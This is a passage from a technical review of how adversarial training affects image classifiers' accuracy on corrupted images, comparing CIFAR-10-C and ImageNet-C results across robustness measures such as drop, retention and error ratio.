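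Real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, for example, so broad patches of light and dark vary a lot between images and fine pixel-by-pixel patterns vary little. If $\Sigma$ describes this uneven variation and the corruption adds independent noise of variance $s^2$ to every pixel, the two accuracies become:

$$a_{\text{clean}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta}}\right)\qquad\qquad a_{\text{noisy}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^{\top}\Sigma\,\theta+s^2\|\theta\|^2}}\right)$$

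The noise now harms some classifiers more than others. A classifier that puts large weights on patterns that vary little in clean images can have high clean accuracy, but the noise swamps those patterns. Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can therefore have very different accuracy under noise, so no single trend line fits both.

To test the explanation, Miller and colleagues replaced the independent noise with noise that varies across pixels the way CIFAR-10 images do. The $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This is good evidence that the mismatch between noise and images breaks the trend. However, real networks are not linear classifiers, and the theory doesn't predict which other corruptions follow a line.

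The same formulas suggest why adversarial training could help with noise. In a linear classifier, an $\ell_2$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can reduce the margin of a correct answer by $\varepsilon\|\theta\|$. Training against it discourages large weights, and $\|\theta\|$ also determines the damage from noise. Miller and colleagues found that ridge regularization, a standard penalty on large weights, improves effective robustness in this setting. This mechanism is plausible, but on CIFAR-10 a trend line gives a poor estimate of the accuracy to expect on noisy images without adversarial training.

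Miller and colleagues observed that accuracy under many corruptions follows a line more closely on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but they left the reason open. A study that reports effective robustness on corruptions should still plot the standard models for each corruption type and give the scatter around the line, because where the $R^2$ is 0.44, a model several points above the line may be within the normal scatter.

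### Standard models with low clean accuracy

Adversarially trained networks are often less accurate than any standard model used to fit the line. Of the standard models with a corruption average in Taori and colleagues' appendix, AlexNet has the lowest clean accuracy, 56.5%. The ResNet-50 adversarially trained with a budget of 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 47.9%, so its effective robustness of +12 depends on extending the line beyond the data.

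The choice of scale can greatly change a network's effective robustness. At 47.9% clean accuracy, the recovered curve predicts a corruption accuracy of about 12%. An ordinary straight line that agrees with the curve at 60% and 80% clean accuracy would predict 3%, which would raise the network's effective robustness by 9 points.

In Taori and colleagues' results, a single line does not fit ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and more accurate models improve steeply, so Taori and colleagues had to fit separate lines below and above ResNet-50's accuracy. Miller and colleagues later added simple, inaccurate classifiers to several ImageNet tests. These classifiers fell near the existing line on ImageNetV2 but not on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings.

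A researcher can fill the gap by training weaker standard models. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and also tested them after every pass through the training data. Models trained on less data or for fewer passes had lower clean accuracy but stayed on the existing trend line. This held for fog, with an $R^2$ above 0.99. One could therefore compare a CIFAR-10 network with 84% clean accuracy, like the one Hou and Liu trained with a budget of 8/255, with standard networks trained on less data so that their clean accuracy is also about 84%. Taori and colleagues trained ImageNet models on as little as 1/32 of the training images and found no effect on effective robustness, but they tested on ImageNetV2, not on corruptions.

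The few standard models with low clean accuracy in the corruption results do not agree with each other:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet v2, smallest version | 60.6 | 23.6 |
| ResNet-50, semi-supervised with a rotation task | 60.9 | 26.4 |
| ResNet-50, semi-supervised with an "exemplar" task | 61.6 | 33.9 |

Taori and colleagues count the two semi-supervised networks, which learned partly from unlabeled images, as standard. Two of the adversarially trained ResNet-50s have similar clean accuracies (60.5% and 62.4%) and corruption accuracies of 29.4% and 32.4%. They look robust next to the ShuffleNet, but the exemplar network, which had no adversarial training, does better than either on corrupted images.

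### What counts as a standard model

The baseline also depends on which models a researcher calls standard. Taori and colleagues included networks trained with AutoAugment and RandAugment, which distort training images to improve clean accuracy, but excluded those trained with AugMix, which distorts them to improve robustness. Yet an EfficientNet-B7 with RandAugment is about 5 points above the recovered curve and a ResNet-50 with AugMix is about 3 points above it, so the purpose of a training method doesn't reliably predict its effect on robustness.

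If the reference models already include some protection against corruption, the curve is higher and a new method appears less effective. Removing every model that does well would have the opposite effect and make the argument circular. A researcher studying only adversarial training can avoid much of this problem by using the same architecture and data augmentation for the reference models and the model under test. Taori and colleagues' models all date from 2020 or earlier, so newer reference models may also shift the curve.

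### Models trained on different data

Using a baseline curve assumes that accuracy on one clean test set measures general ability. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* that this assumption fails when models are trained on different datasets. They compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and tested both on ImageNetV2. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the horizontal axis was ImageNet accuracy, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it was accuracy on held-out YFCC images.

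A model does relatively badly on a clean test set that doesn't match its training data, so the trend line predicts low accuracy for it on corrupted images too. The model then exceeds the prediction without being unusually robust.

Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict from two clean accuracies, $x$ and $y$, one for each training dataset. The line becomes a plane:

$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x,y)=w_x\operatorname{logit}(x)+w_y\operatorname{logit}(y)+b$$

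The models tested were trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a mixture of the two. On CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the ImageNet models had an average effective robustness of +3.9 points when the prediction used CIFAR-10 accuracy alone. Using both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet accuracy reduced this to +0.6 points and lowered the average prediction error over all models from 2.2 to 0.95 points. Most of the apparent robustness had come from the choice of clean test set. This method requires a labelled test set for each training dataset and enough models to fit a plane, which becomes harder with more than two datasets.

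This matters for corruption tests when one of the models was trained on extra images, as many recent ones were. It may also matter for adversarial training on a single dataset. If a network is trained only on altered images, the unaltered test images also differ slightly from its training data, so by Shi and colleagues' reasoning its clean accuracy could understate its general ability and inflate its effective robustness. They did not test this, and it is not clear that a second clean test set would fix it.

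Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that accuracy on clean and shifted data can be negatively correlated when the training data is noisy and contains nuisance features, which carry no useful information about the label. They also proved conditions under which a linear classifier must have a large error on shifted data. If the trend line slopes downward, a model that lost clean accuracy would be expected to gain accuracy on the corrupted images, so the usual correction would penalise less accurate models instead of favouring them.

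## One adversarially trained model, corruption by corruption

The adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested averages 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, against 76.3% for their standard network, although its clean accuracy is lower (about 87% against 95%). Adversarial training therefore looks better by both absolute accuracy on corrupted images and the drop from clean accuracy. But the average combines large gains on some corruptions with large losses on others.

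### The two networks

Ford and colleagues took their two networks from Mądry and colleagues, who reported clean accuracies of 95.2% for the standard network and 87.3% for the one trained adversarially with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports 87.25% for what is almost certainly the same adversarially trained network, since its accuracies on all 15 corruptions match Ford and colleagues' to within 0.1 points.

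The origin of the standard network is less clear. Ford and colleagues list it in their results as a Wide-ResNet-28-10, the same design they trained on noisy images with their own recipe. If the standard network also came from that recipe, differences in training or image preprocessing could explain part of the results. The comparison also includes only one network of each kind, so a gap of a point or less means little.

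### Three outcomes

Each change below is the adversarially trained network's figure minus the standard network's, using clean accuracies of 87.3% for the adversarially trained network and 95.2% for the standard one. An improvement is a positive change in accuracy or a negative change in the drop.

| Corruption | Standard (%) | Adversarially trained (%) | Change in accuracy | Change in drop | Result |
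|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | +29.1 | −37.0 | Better on both |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | +23.5 | −31.4 | Better on both |
| Speckle noise | 62.8 | 81.8 | +19.0 | −26.9 | Better on both |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | +15.5 | −23.4 | Better on both |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | +11.3 | −19.2 | Better on both |
| JPEG | 77.2 | 85.4 | +8.2 | −16.1 | Better on both |
| Gaussian blur | 75.3 | 82.1 | +6.8 | −14.7 | Better on both |
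| Zoom blur | 79.9 | 82.8 | +2.9 | −10.8 | Better on both |
| Snow | 83.3 | 82.6 | −0.7 | −7.2 | Reversal |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | −0.7 | −7.2 | Reversal |
| Defocus blur | 85.5 | 83.5 | −2.0 | −5.9 | Reversal |
| Elastic | 84.8 | 81.8 | −3.0 | −4.9 | Reversal |
| Brightness | 94.0 | 87.1 | −6.9 | −1.0 | Mostly general loss |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | −15.2 | +7.3 | Worse on both |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | −17.7 | +9.8 | Worse on both |
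| Average | 76.3 | 80.9 | +4.6 | −12.5 | Better on both |

The largest gain is on glass blur, which costs the standard network 44 points of accuracy and the adversarially trained one only 7.

On snow, the two networks are almost equally accurate, but the standard network has dropped by about 12 points from its clean accuracy and the adversarially trained one by less than 5. Adversarial training looks like a clear success when measured by this drop, but it doesn't help someone who needs correct labels in snow.

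Brightness is also a reversal, but a one-point change in the drop is too small to matter much. Both networks classify brightened images almost as accurately as clean ones, so nearly all of the 6.9-point gap already exists on clean images.

Every corruption except brightness would stay in the same group for any loss of clean accuracy between 3.0 and 15.2 points.

### General loss and specific harm

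The change in accuracy on each corruption combines the loss of clean accuracy, which is always 7.9 points, with the change in the drop from clean to corrupted accuracy, which varies by corruption. On fog, accuracy falls by 17.7 points, of which 7.9 come from the loss of clean accuracy and 9.8 from a larger drop. On contrast, the drop grows by 7.3 points. On glass blur, the drop shrinks by 37.0 points, far more than the loss of clean accuracy.

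Ford and colleagues' results for each severity show the specific harm growing:

| Severity | Fog, standard (%) | Fog, adversarially trained (%) | Gap | Contrast, standard (%) | Contrast, adversarially trained (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.9 | 86.8 | 8.2 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 84.7 | 10.1 | 94.2 | 84.6 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 79.2 | 14.8 | 93.7 | 82.1 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 91.7 | 68.4 | 23.3 | 92.5 | 76.4 | 16.1 |
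| 5 | 76.6 | 44.2 | 32.4 | 85.7 | 55.3 | 30.4 |

In the lightest fog, the gap is almost the same as on clean images. In the heaviest, it is four times as large.

This calculation assumes that a network with 7.9 points less clean accuracy should also lose 7.9 points on corrupted images. Averaged over severities, fog and contrast also look worse after adversarial training when measured by retention, the error ratio or log-odds. A baseline curve for standard networks could give a different answer. If its slope were steeper than about 1.19 on the logit scale, a standard network with 87.3% clean accuracy would be expected to do at least as badly on both corruptions as the adversarially trained one. This is possible, since the average over ImageNet corruptions had a slope of 1.41, but fog and contrast on CIFAR-10 may have quite different slopes.

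Better evidence comes from Kireev and colleagues, who trained ResNet-18 networks with a much smaller budget. Clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, but accuracy fell by 11.0 points on fog and 12.9 on contrast. A general loss of accuracy could explain these drops only if the baseline had a slope of about 2.8 for fog and 2.2 for contrast, which seems unlikely. On brightness, accuracy fell by 1.3 points, again about as much as on clean images. Accuracy improved on the other 12 corruptions, including the four that show reversals in Ford and colleagues' results.

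### A different standard network

Yin and colleagues compared the adversarially trained network with their own standard network, which has 96.3% clean accuracy. Fourteen of the 15 corruptions give the same result as before. The exception is contrast, where their standard network is 82.3% accurate. Against this network, adversarial training lowers accuracy by 5.3 points on contrast and 9.0 points on clean images, so contrast becomes a reversal instead of a specific harm.

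Standard networks evidently differ widely in accuracy on low-contrast images. Kireev and colleagues' standard ResNet-18 gets 76.4% of them right and Ford and colleagues' network gets 92.2%, although both are about 95% accurate on clean images. On fog, all three standard networks score between 88% and 91%.

Preprocessing may explain the difference. Mądry and colleagues standardized each image by rescaling its pixel values to a common average and spread, which partly undoes a loss of contrast. If Ford and colleagues' standard network used the same step, it is the better match for the adversarially trained one. None of these papers tests this explanation, so the evidence for specific harm on contrast relies more on Kireev and colleagues' matched networks. The evidence on fog is consistent across all three comparisons.

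### How the mix of corruptions changes the average

Ford and colleagues' average includes two of the extra tuning types, speckle noise and Gaussian blur, and leaves out Gaussian noise and frost. The adversarially trained network is 4.6 points more accurate than the standard one on this average, but it would be 1.5 points less accurate if glass blur and the three kinds of noise were excluded.

Fog and contrast are two of the 15 types, or 13% of the images. If they made up about 33%, with the other types in equal shares, the two networks would have the same average accuracy. Their average drops would be equal if the share were about 65%. An operator whose cameras often face fog could therefore reasonably reject a network that does better on the benchmark.

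Weighting by a standard network's errors can also reverse the result. This adversarially trained network has an mCE of 114% when Ford and colleagues' standard network is the reference, and Yin and colleagues report 108% with their own.

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, compared five forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The five networks rank in the same order on corrupted images as on clean ones, and four of them lose between 7.1 and 7.9 points from clean to corrupted images. Most of the difference in corruption accuracy among those four is therefore general loss. But the results are averaged over 19 corruption types, which would also hide any specific harm on fog or contrast.

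### Why fog and contrast?

An image can be written as a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves form broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves form fine detail. Yin and colleagues subtracted clean CIFAR-10 images from their corrupted versions and found that fog and contrast mostly alter low frequencies, while noise affects high frequencies much more. They proposed that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns. This would help against noise and many kinds of blur, but hurt when a corruption disturbs the broad patterns.

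To test this, they added noise of a fixed size, limited to certain frequencies. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. On high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did far better.

They also trained a network on ordinary images with the fine detail filtered out. Its accuracy was higher than their standard network's on glass blur (88% vs. 57%) but lower on fog (82% vs. 90%) and contrast (69% vs. 82%). Its clean accuracy was only 3.9 points lower. Reliance on low frequencies can therefore produce much the same pattern without adversarial training. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) found a similar trade-off when it directly trained networks to respond more to low or high frequencies.

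The size of the change to the image is a poor alternative explanation. Kireev and colleagues measured an average $\ell_2$ change of 13.0 for the most severe brightness corruption and 10.2 for the most severe fog, yet only fog causes much specific harm. Brightness also fits the frequency explanation poorly, because a uniform change in brightness is a low-frequency change.

In another experiment, Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest a network can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad patterns, because natural images are concentrated in low frequencies. Frequency thus explains the gains on noise better than the harm on fog.

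The harm on fog is also avoidable. Kireev and colleagues tested AdvProp, which keeps clean images in training and gives them their own normalization layers. Its accuracy on fog was 88.2%, close to the standard network's 88.5%, though it still lost 7.8 points on contrast.

### Newer models

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) tested 6,466 network designs after adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The networks were no longer robust to fog and contrast at the highest severity. Designs that resisted attacks better also tended to do better on the other corruptions, but not on contrast. The weakness is therefore common to many designs, but we can't tell from adversarially trained networks alone how much of it the training caused.

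For comparison, *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tested larger models that caption photographs, using either the standard CLIP image encoder or one of three adversarially trained encoders. Two of these, FARE and Sim-CLIP, are versions of CLIP with further adversarial training, and the third is the paper's own choice. The table gives the percentage fall in caption score from the lowest corruption severity to the highest.

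| Corruption | CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | Robust-LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 |
| Contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |
| Brightness | 3.9 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 7.2 |

The weakness on fog and contrast is even clearer here than on CIFAR-10, but the gains on noise and blur do not appear. Standard CLIP performs best on every type of corruption, and the scores of FARE and Sim-CLIP fall by more than half on noise and blur too.

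One possible reason is that CLIP learned from web images, which include noisy and blurred pictures. Another is that standard models trained on larger photographs may rely less on fine detail. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) examined the frequencies of the changes that attacks make to images and found that a standard ImageNet model relied less on high frequencies than a standard CIFAR-10 model. Adversarial training would then have less of this reliance to correct.

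## Studies whose verdict on adversarial training depends on the measure

Published studies reach different conclusions about whether adversarial training helps on corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the perturbation budget, which earlier researchers had not adjusted for corruptions when they tested publicly available networks. The measure matters too. Most of these studies base their verdict on corruption accuracy alone, but several also report clean accuracy. Those two figures are enough to calculate the accuracy drop, retention and error ratio, and to check whether the verdict would change.

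One number predicts the outcome. Let $r$ be the points of corruption accuracy that adversarial training costs for each point of clean accuracy it costs. If the standard network has clean accuracy $x_0$ and corruption accuracy $y_0$, the adversarially trained network is better on each measure when:

$$\text{retention:}\ \ r<\frac{y_0}{x_0}\qquad\quad \text{drop:}\ \ r<1\qquad\quad \text{error ratio:}\ \ r<\frac{1-y_0}{1-x_0}$$

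For a standard network with 76% clean and 39% corruption accuracy, the limits on $r$ are about 0.5 for retention, 1 for the drop and 2.5 for the error ratio. If $r$ is 0.8, adversarial training is worse on corruption accuracy and retention but better on the drop and the error ratio. If corruption accuracy rises while clean accuracy falls, $r$ is negative and adversarial training is better on every measure.

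### How the budget changes the verdict

Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets and tested them on the 15 standard corruptions. In the table below, "about" marks figures that depend on an estimate of clean accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 20.5 | 0.78 | 5.2 |
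| $\ell_\infty$, budget 1/255 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 10.6 | 0.89 | 2.6 |
| $\ell_\infty$, budget 8/255 | about 84 | 73.8 | about 10 | about 0.88 | about 1.6 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 0.1 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 10.2 | 0.89 | 2.6 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 0.5 | about 86 | 79.4 | about 7 | about 0.92 | about 1.5 |
| $\ell_2$, budget 1 | about 80 | 73.7 | about 6 | about 0.92 | about 1.3 |

With a budget of 1/255, adversarial training is better on every measure. With 8/255, it slightly lowers corruption accuracy but is better on the other three measures as long as clean accuracy is below 94.1%. Kireev and colleagues do not report clean accuracy for the 8/255 network, but it is almost certainly below that threshold, since even the 1/255 network has only 93.3%. A ResNet-18 that Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues trained with the 8/255 budget had a clean accuracy of 83.8%, close to Hou and Liu's figure. At 84%, $r$ is about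 0.07, far below all three limits.

Clean accuracy for the larger $\ell_2$ budgets is estimated from accuracy on brightened images. Kireev and colleagues report both figures for seven ResNet-18s, and accuracy on brightened images is 1.5 to 2.0 points below clean accuracy. The two were almost equal for Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The network with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1 classifies 79.0% of brightened images correctly, so its clean accuracy is probably between 79% and 81%. The verdict on this network also reverses on all three measures.

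The best budget therefore also depends on the measure. Corruption accuracy is highest at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.1, whereas the drop and the error ratio are best at a budget of 1, the largest that Kireev and colleagues tried. A researcher who tuned the budget to minimize the drop would thus choose a network that is less accurate than the standard one on both clean and corrupted images.

Kireev and colleagues chose their perturbation budgets by accuracy on the same 15 corruptions they used for the final test, which could have exaggerated the gains. On CIFAR-10, they got the same budgets when they used the four extra corruption types instead. The gain also held on a larger network, a Wide-ResNet-28-10, where corruption accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.8% with $\ell_\infty$ training and to 85.5% with $\ell_2$ training.

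Kireev and colleagues also measured calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 reduced this error from 16.6% to 10.8%, and larger budgets tended to reduce it further. They note that this is expected, because a classifier that gives every class the same probability is perfectly calibrated. Calibration error, like the accuracy drop, can therefore be low even when a classifier is inaccurate.

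### Small gains on larger images

Kireev and colleagues repeated the comparison on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also tested a network trained with Fast PAT, a form of adversarial training that limits how much altering an image changes a neural network's activations, instead of how much it changes the pixel values.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | Fast PAT |
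|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 86.6 | 86.5 | 86.3 | 71.5 |
| Severity 1 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 61.7 |
| Severity 2 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 58.3 | 52.7 |
| Severity 3 | 47.3 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 45.7 |
| Severity 4 | 35.2 | 36.2 | 37.0 | 36.6 |
| Severity 5 | 25.4 | 27.4 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| Average, all severities | 47.5 | 47.7 | 48.4 | 45.2 |

The gain is 0.2 points from $\ell_\infty$ training and 0.9 points from $\ell_2$ training. Clean accuracy hardly changes, so both networks are also slightly better than the standard one on the other measures. For $\ell_2$ training, for example, the drop shrinks from 39.1 to 37.9 points and retention rises from 0.55 to 0.56.

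Such small gains are not reliable just because the measures agree. Kireev and colleagues trained one of their CIFAR-10 networks with three random seeds, and its corruption accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The 0.2-point gain on ImageNet-100 could easily be chance. The gain also depends on the severity of the corruption, because the $\ell_\infty$ network is slightly worse than the standard one at the three mildest levels and better at the two harshest.

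The reversal is much clearer for Fast PAT. Its corruption accuracy is 2.3 points lower than the standard network's, but its clean accuracy is 15.1 points lower, so $r$ is only 0.15. Fast PAT has a smaller drop (26.3 points against 39.1), higher retention (0.63 against 0.55) and a lower error ratio (1.9 against 3.9), so all three measures favour it.

Fast PAT also has higher absolute accuracy than the standard network at severities 4 and 5. Measuring only at the highest severity, as some studies do, would show a gain of 3.7 points, whereas the average over all severities shows a loss. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the Fast PAT network is a ResNet-50 that Kireev and colleagues took from the method's developers, while the others are smaller ResNet-18s.

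### Two ResNet-50s on the full ImageNet

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), Rusak, Schott and colleagues tested several adversarially trained networks released by other researchers on the full ImageNet-C benchmark. They concluded that ordinary adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness to corruption, especially to fog and contrast. Amerehi and Healy (2025) reached a similar conclusion with a network they trained themselves. The two results are similar in corruption accuracy but differ on the other measures.

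| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rusak and colleagues, standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 36.9 | 0.52 | 2.54 |
| Rusak and colleagues, adversarially trained | 60.5 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 0.48 | 1.79 |
| Amerehi and Healy, standard | 79.1 | 41.9 | 37.2 | 0.53 | 2.78 |
| Amerehi and Healy, adversarially trained | 67.8 | 28.6 | 39.2 | 0.42 | 2.22 |

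In Rusak and colleagues' comparison, the adversarially trained network lost 15.6 points of clean accuracy and 10.1 points of corruption accuracy, so $r$ is 0.65, which is above the limit for retention and below the limit for the drop. The drop and the error ratio therefore reverse the verdict, while retention supports it. These results are the same when the three noise corruptions are left out.

Rusak and colleagues wrote that clean accuracy strongly influences ImageNet-C results and could be seen as an upper limit on them, so they compared their methods on a single architecture. This is a good control for methods that do not change clean accuracy, but it does not help with adversarial training, which lowers clean accuracy even when the architecture stays the same.

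Their comparison of two ResNet-152s is harder to settle because it omits clean accuracy. Corruption accuracy was 45.0% for the standard network and 35.0% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network would have the smaller drop from clean to corruption accuracy if adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by more than 10 points. It would retain a larger share of its clean accuracy only if training lowered clean accuracy by more than 22% of the standard network's. Among the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel compared with standard ones, the average loss of clean accuracy was 8.5 points and the largest was 20.5, so it is quite possible that the adversarially trained network had the smaller drop.

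The choice of corruptions can matter as much as the measure. Universal adversarial training teaches a network to resist a single change that would fool it when added to almost any image. It raised AlexNet's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 21.1% to 22.2%, but lowered it from 23.9% to 23.1% when the average left out the noise corruptions.

Amerehi and Healy's "mCE" is another average error that isn't divided by AlexNet's errors. On the usual scale, their 58.06% and 71.41% would be roughly 74% and 90%.

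In this comparison $r$ is 1.18, so the drop and retention both support Amerehi and Healy's conclusion that adversarial training did harm. Only the error ratio improved, as it does whenever clean error grows by a larger percentage than corruption error. By their figures, adversarial training raised clean error by 54% and corruption error by 23%. On the log-odds scale the two networks are practically tied, with falls of 1.658 for the standard network and 1.661 for the adversarially trained one.

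The baseline curve recovered from Taori and colleagues' results would favour adversarial training here. The standard network is about 9 points below the curve and the adversarially trained one about 2 points below it. The curve comes from older networks and a slightly different mix of corruptions, so the exact distances mean little. But the gap between the two distances shows that an $r$ of 1.18 is not unusually high for ImageNet. Ordinary networks near ResNet-50's accuracy differ there by about 1.9 points on corrupted images for each point on clean ones.

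Amerehi and Healy took a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on adversarial images for ten more epochs on ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.03, or almost 8/255. They do not make clear whether the standard network also had ten extra epochs. If it did not, some of the lost accuracy could come from the extra training itself rather than the adversarial images.

Amerehi and Healy used an error ratio themselves in another test, on ImageNet-X, which labels ImageNet photographs with 16 factors that can cause mistakes, such as pose, size and colour. For each factor, they divided the model's error on the affected photographs by its overall error. The standard network had the lower overall error, but the adversarially trained networks had lower error ratios for unusual styles and textures.

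### Choosing between forms of adversarial training

The same problem arises when comparing forms of adversarial training. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues (2025) introduced Adv-DPNP, which gives each class a reference point inside the network and updates that point using clean images only. They compared five methods, all using ResNet-18s trained with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and reported that Adv-DPNP had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

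| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Drop (points) | Retention | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 76.73 | 7.90 | 0.907 | 1.51 |
| Plain adversarial training | 83.78 | 76.16 | 7.62 | 0.909 | 1.47 |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 73.84 | 7.54 | 0.907 | 1.40 |
| AT-HE | 80.28 | 73.20 | 7.08 | 0.912 | 1.36 |
| MART | 79.60 | 69.04 | 10.56 | 0.867 | 1.52 |

Adv-DPNP ranks first by corruption accuracy and fourth by each of the other measures. It beats plain adversarial training by 0.57 points on corrupted images and 0.85 points on clean ones, so the new method seems to have produced a slightly better classifier, with no sign that corruption affects it less. Someone who wants an accurate network should still prefer it, although a half-point difference between single networks is weak evidence.

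MART ranks last on every measure. Its clean accuracy is 0.7 points below AT-HE's, but its corruption accuracy is 4.2 points below, a much larger gap than its lower clean accuracy would explain.

Amerehi and Healy tested a change to the training labels meant to limit the damage from adversarial training. Each label gains extra entries that record how the image was altered, so the network learns to recognize the alteration as well as the object. Compared with plain adversarial training, this raised clean accuracy from 67.8% to 73.3% and corruption accuracy from 28.6% to 33.6%. Retention also improved, from 0.42 to 0.46. But the drop grew slightly, from 39.2 to 39.7 points, and the error ratio rose from 2.22 to 2.49, so the method looks worse by these two measures even though it made the network more accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

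General accuracy may also explain a pattern in *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which tested a much larger collection of published robust networks, all in the same way. CIFAR-10 networks with higher accuracy under attack also tended to have higher accuracy on corrupted images. But Croce and colleagues note that these networks often had higher clean accuracy too, so the correlation does not show that resistance to attacks is what helps with corruption.

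Their finding that $\ell_2$ networks do particularly well on CIFAR-10-C calls for the same caution. In Bunzel's later survey of the RobustBench collection, the $\ell_2$ networks for CIFAR-10 have an average clean accuracy of 91.8%, against 87.5% for the $\ell_\infty$ networks. An advantage of about four points on corrupted images could therefore come from higher general accuracy rather than greater robustness to corruption. Some of the networks were also trained on extra images, which Croce and colleagues say clearly improves both clean accuracy and accuracy under attack.

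### Verdicts that hold on every measure

Much of the positive evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from networks, such as Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained network, that gained corruption accuracy and lost clean accuracy. For these networks $r$ is negative, so the verdict cannot reverse. Croce and colleagues report that robust networks tend to do significantly better than a standard network on CIFAR-10-C, although highly robust networks have noticeably lower clean accuracy.

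Kireev and colleagues' results on combined methods also hold under every measure. They added RLAT, their variant of adversarial training that alters the network's internal features as well as the pixels, to methods that already improve corruption robustness by distorting the training images, such as AugMix. RLAT raised corruption accuracy in all seven combinations, by 0.6 to 2.5 points. With AugMix on CIFAR-10, for example, corruption accuracy rose from 86.6% to 88.5% while clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 94.8%.

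Rusak and colleagues' own method avoids the problem by leaving clean accuracy unchanged. In adversarial noise training, a second network learns to generate the noise that causes the most classifier errors, while the classifier learns to label images correctly despite it. The noise does not depend on the individual image, and half of the training images stay clean. With noise that can form small patches, the method raised a ResNet-50's corruption accuracy from 39.2% to 50.4% and left clean accuracy at 76.1%. Since clean accuracy is equal, the new network must score better on every measure.

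Part of that gain comes from noise corruptions that resemble the training noise. On the other 12 corruptions, the gain is smaller, from 42.3% to 47.0%, but still clear on every measure. Rusak and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training did harm and that a related method helped, but only the first finding depends on the measure.

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Mu and Gilmer's corrupted digits, on which adversarially trained networks made 2.1 to 2.4 times as many errors as the standard one. Leaving the clean digits out of the averages barely changes this:

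| Network | Clean error (%) | Corruption error (%) | Errors relative to standard | Retention | Error ratio | Error ratio without brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 (standard) | 0.78 | 9.3 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| Conv2, projected gradient descent | 1.60 | 21.2 | 2.27 | 0.80 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Conv3, projected gradient descent | 1.55 | 22.5 | 2.41 | 0.79 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Conv3, generative network | 1.07 | 20.0 | 2.15 | 0.81 | 18.7 | 15.5 |

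The standard network scores better than all three adversarially trained ones on retention and the error ratio, as it does on the drop and relative mCE. Here $r$ is between 14 and 37, so general loss of accuracy can explain almost none of the harm.

Without the brightness corruption, however, the error ratio would favour both networks trained on projected gradient descent attacks, even though they would still make 1.8 to 1.9 times as many errors as the standard network. The standard network's clean error is so low that small differences in clean error change the ratio substantially. Corruption accuracy, the drop and retention still favour the standard network after removing brightness, impulse noise and fog together.

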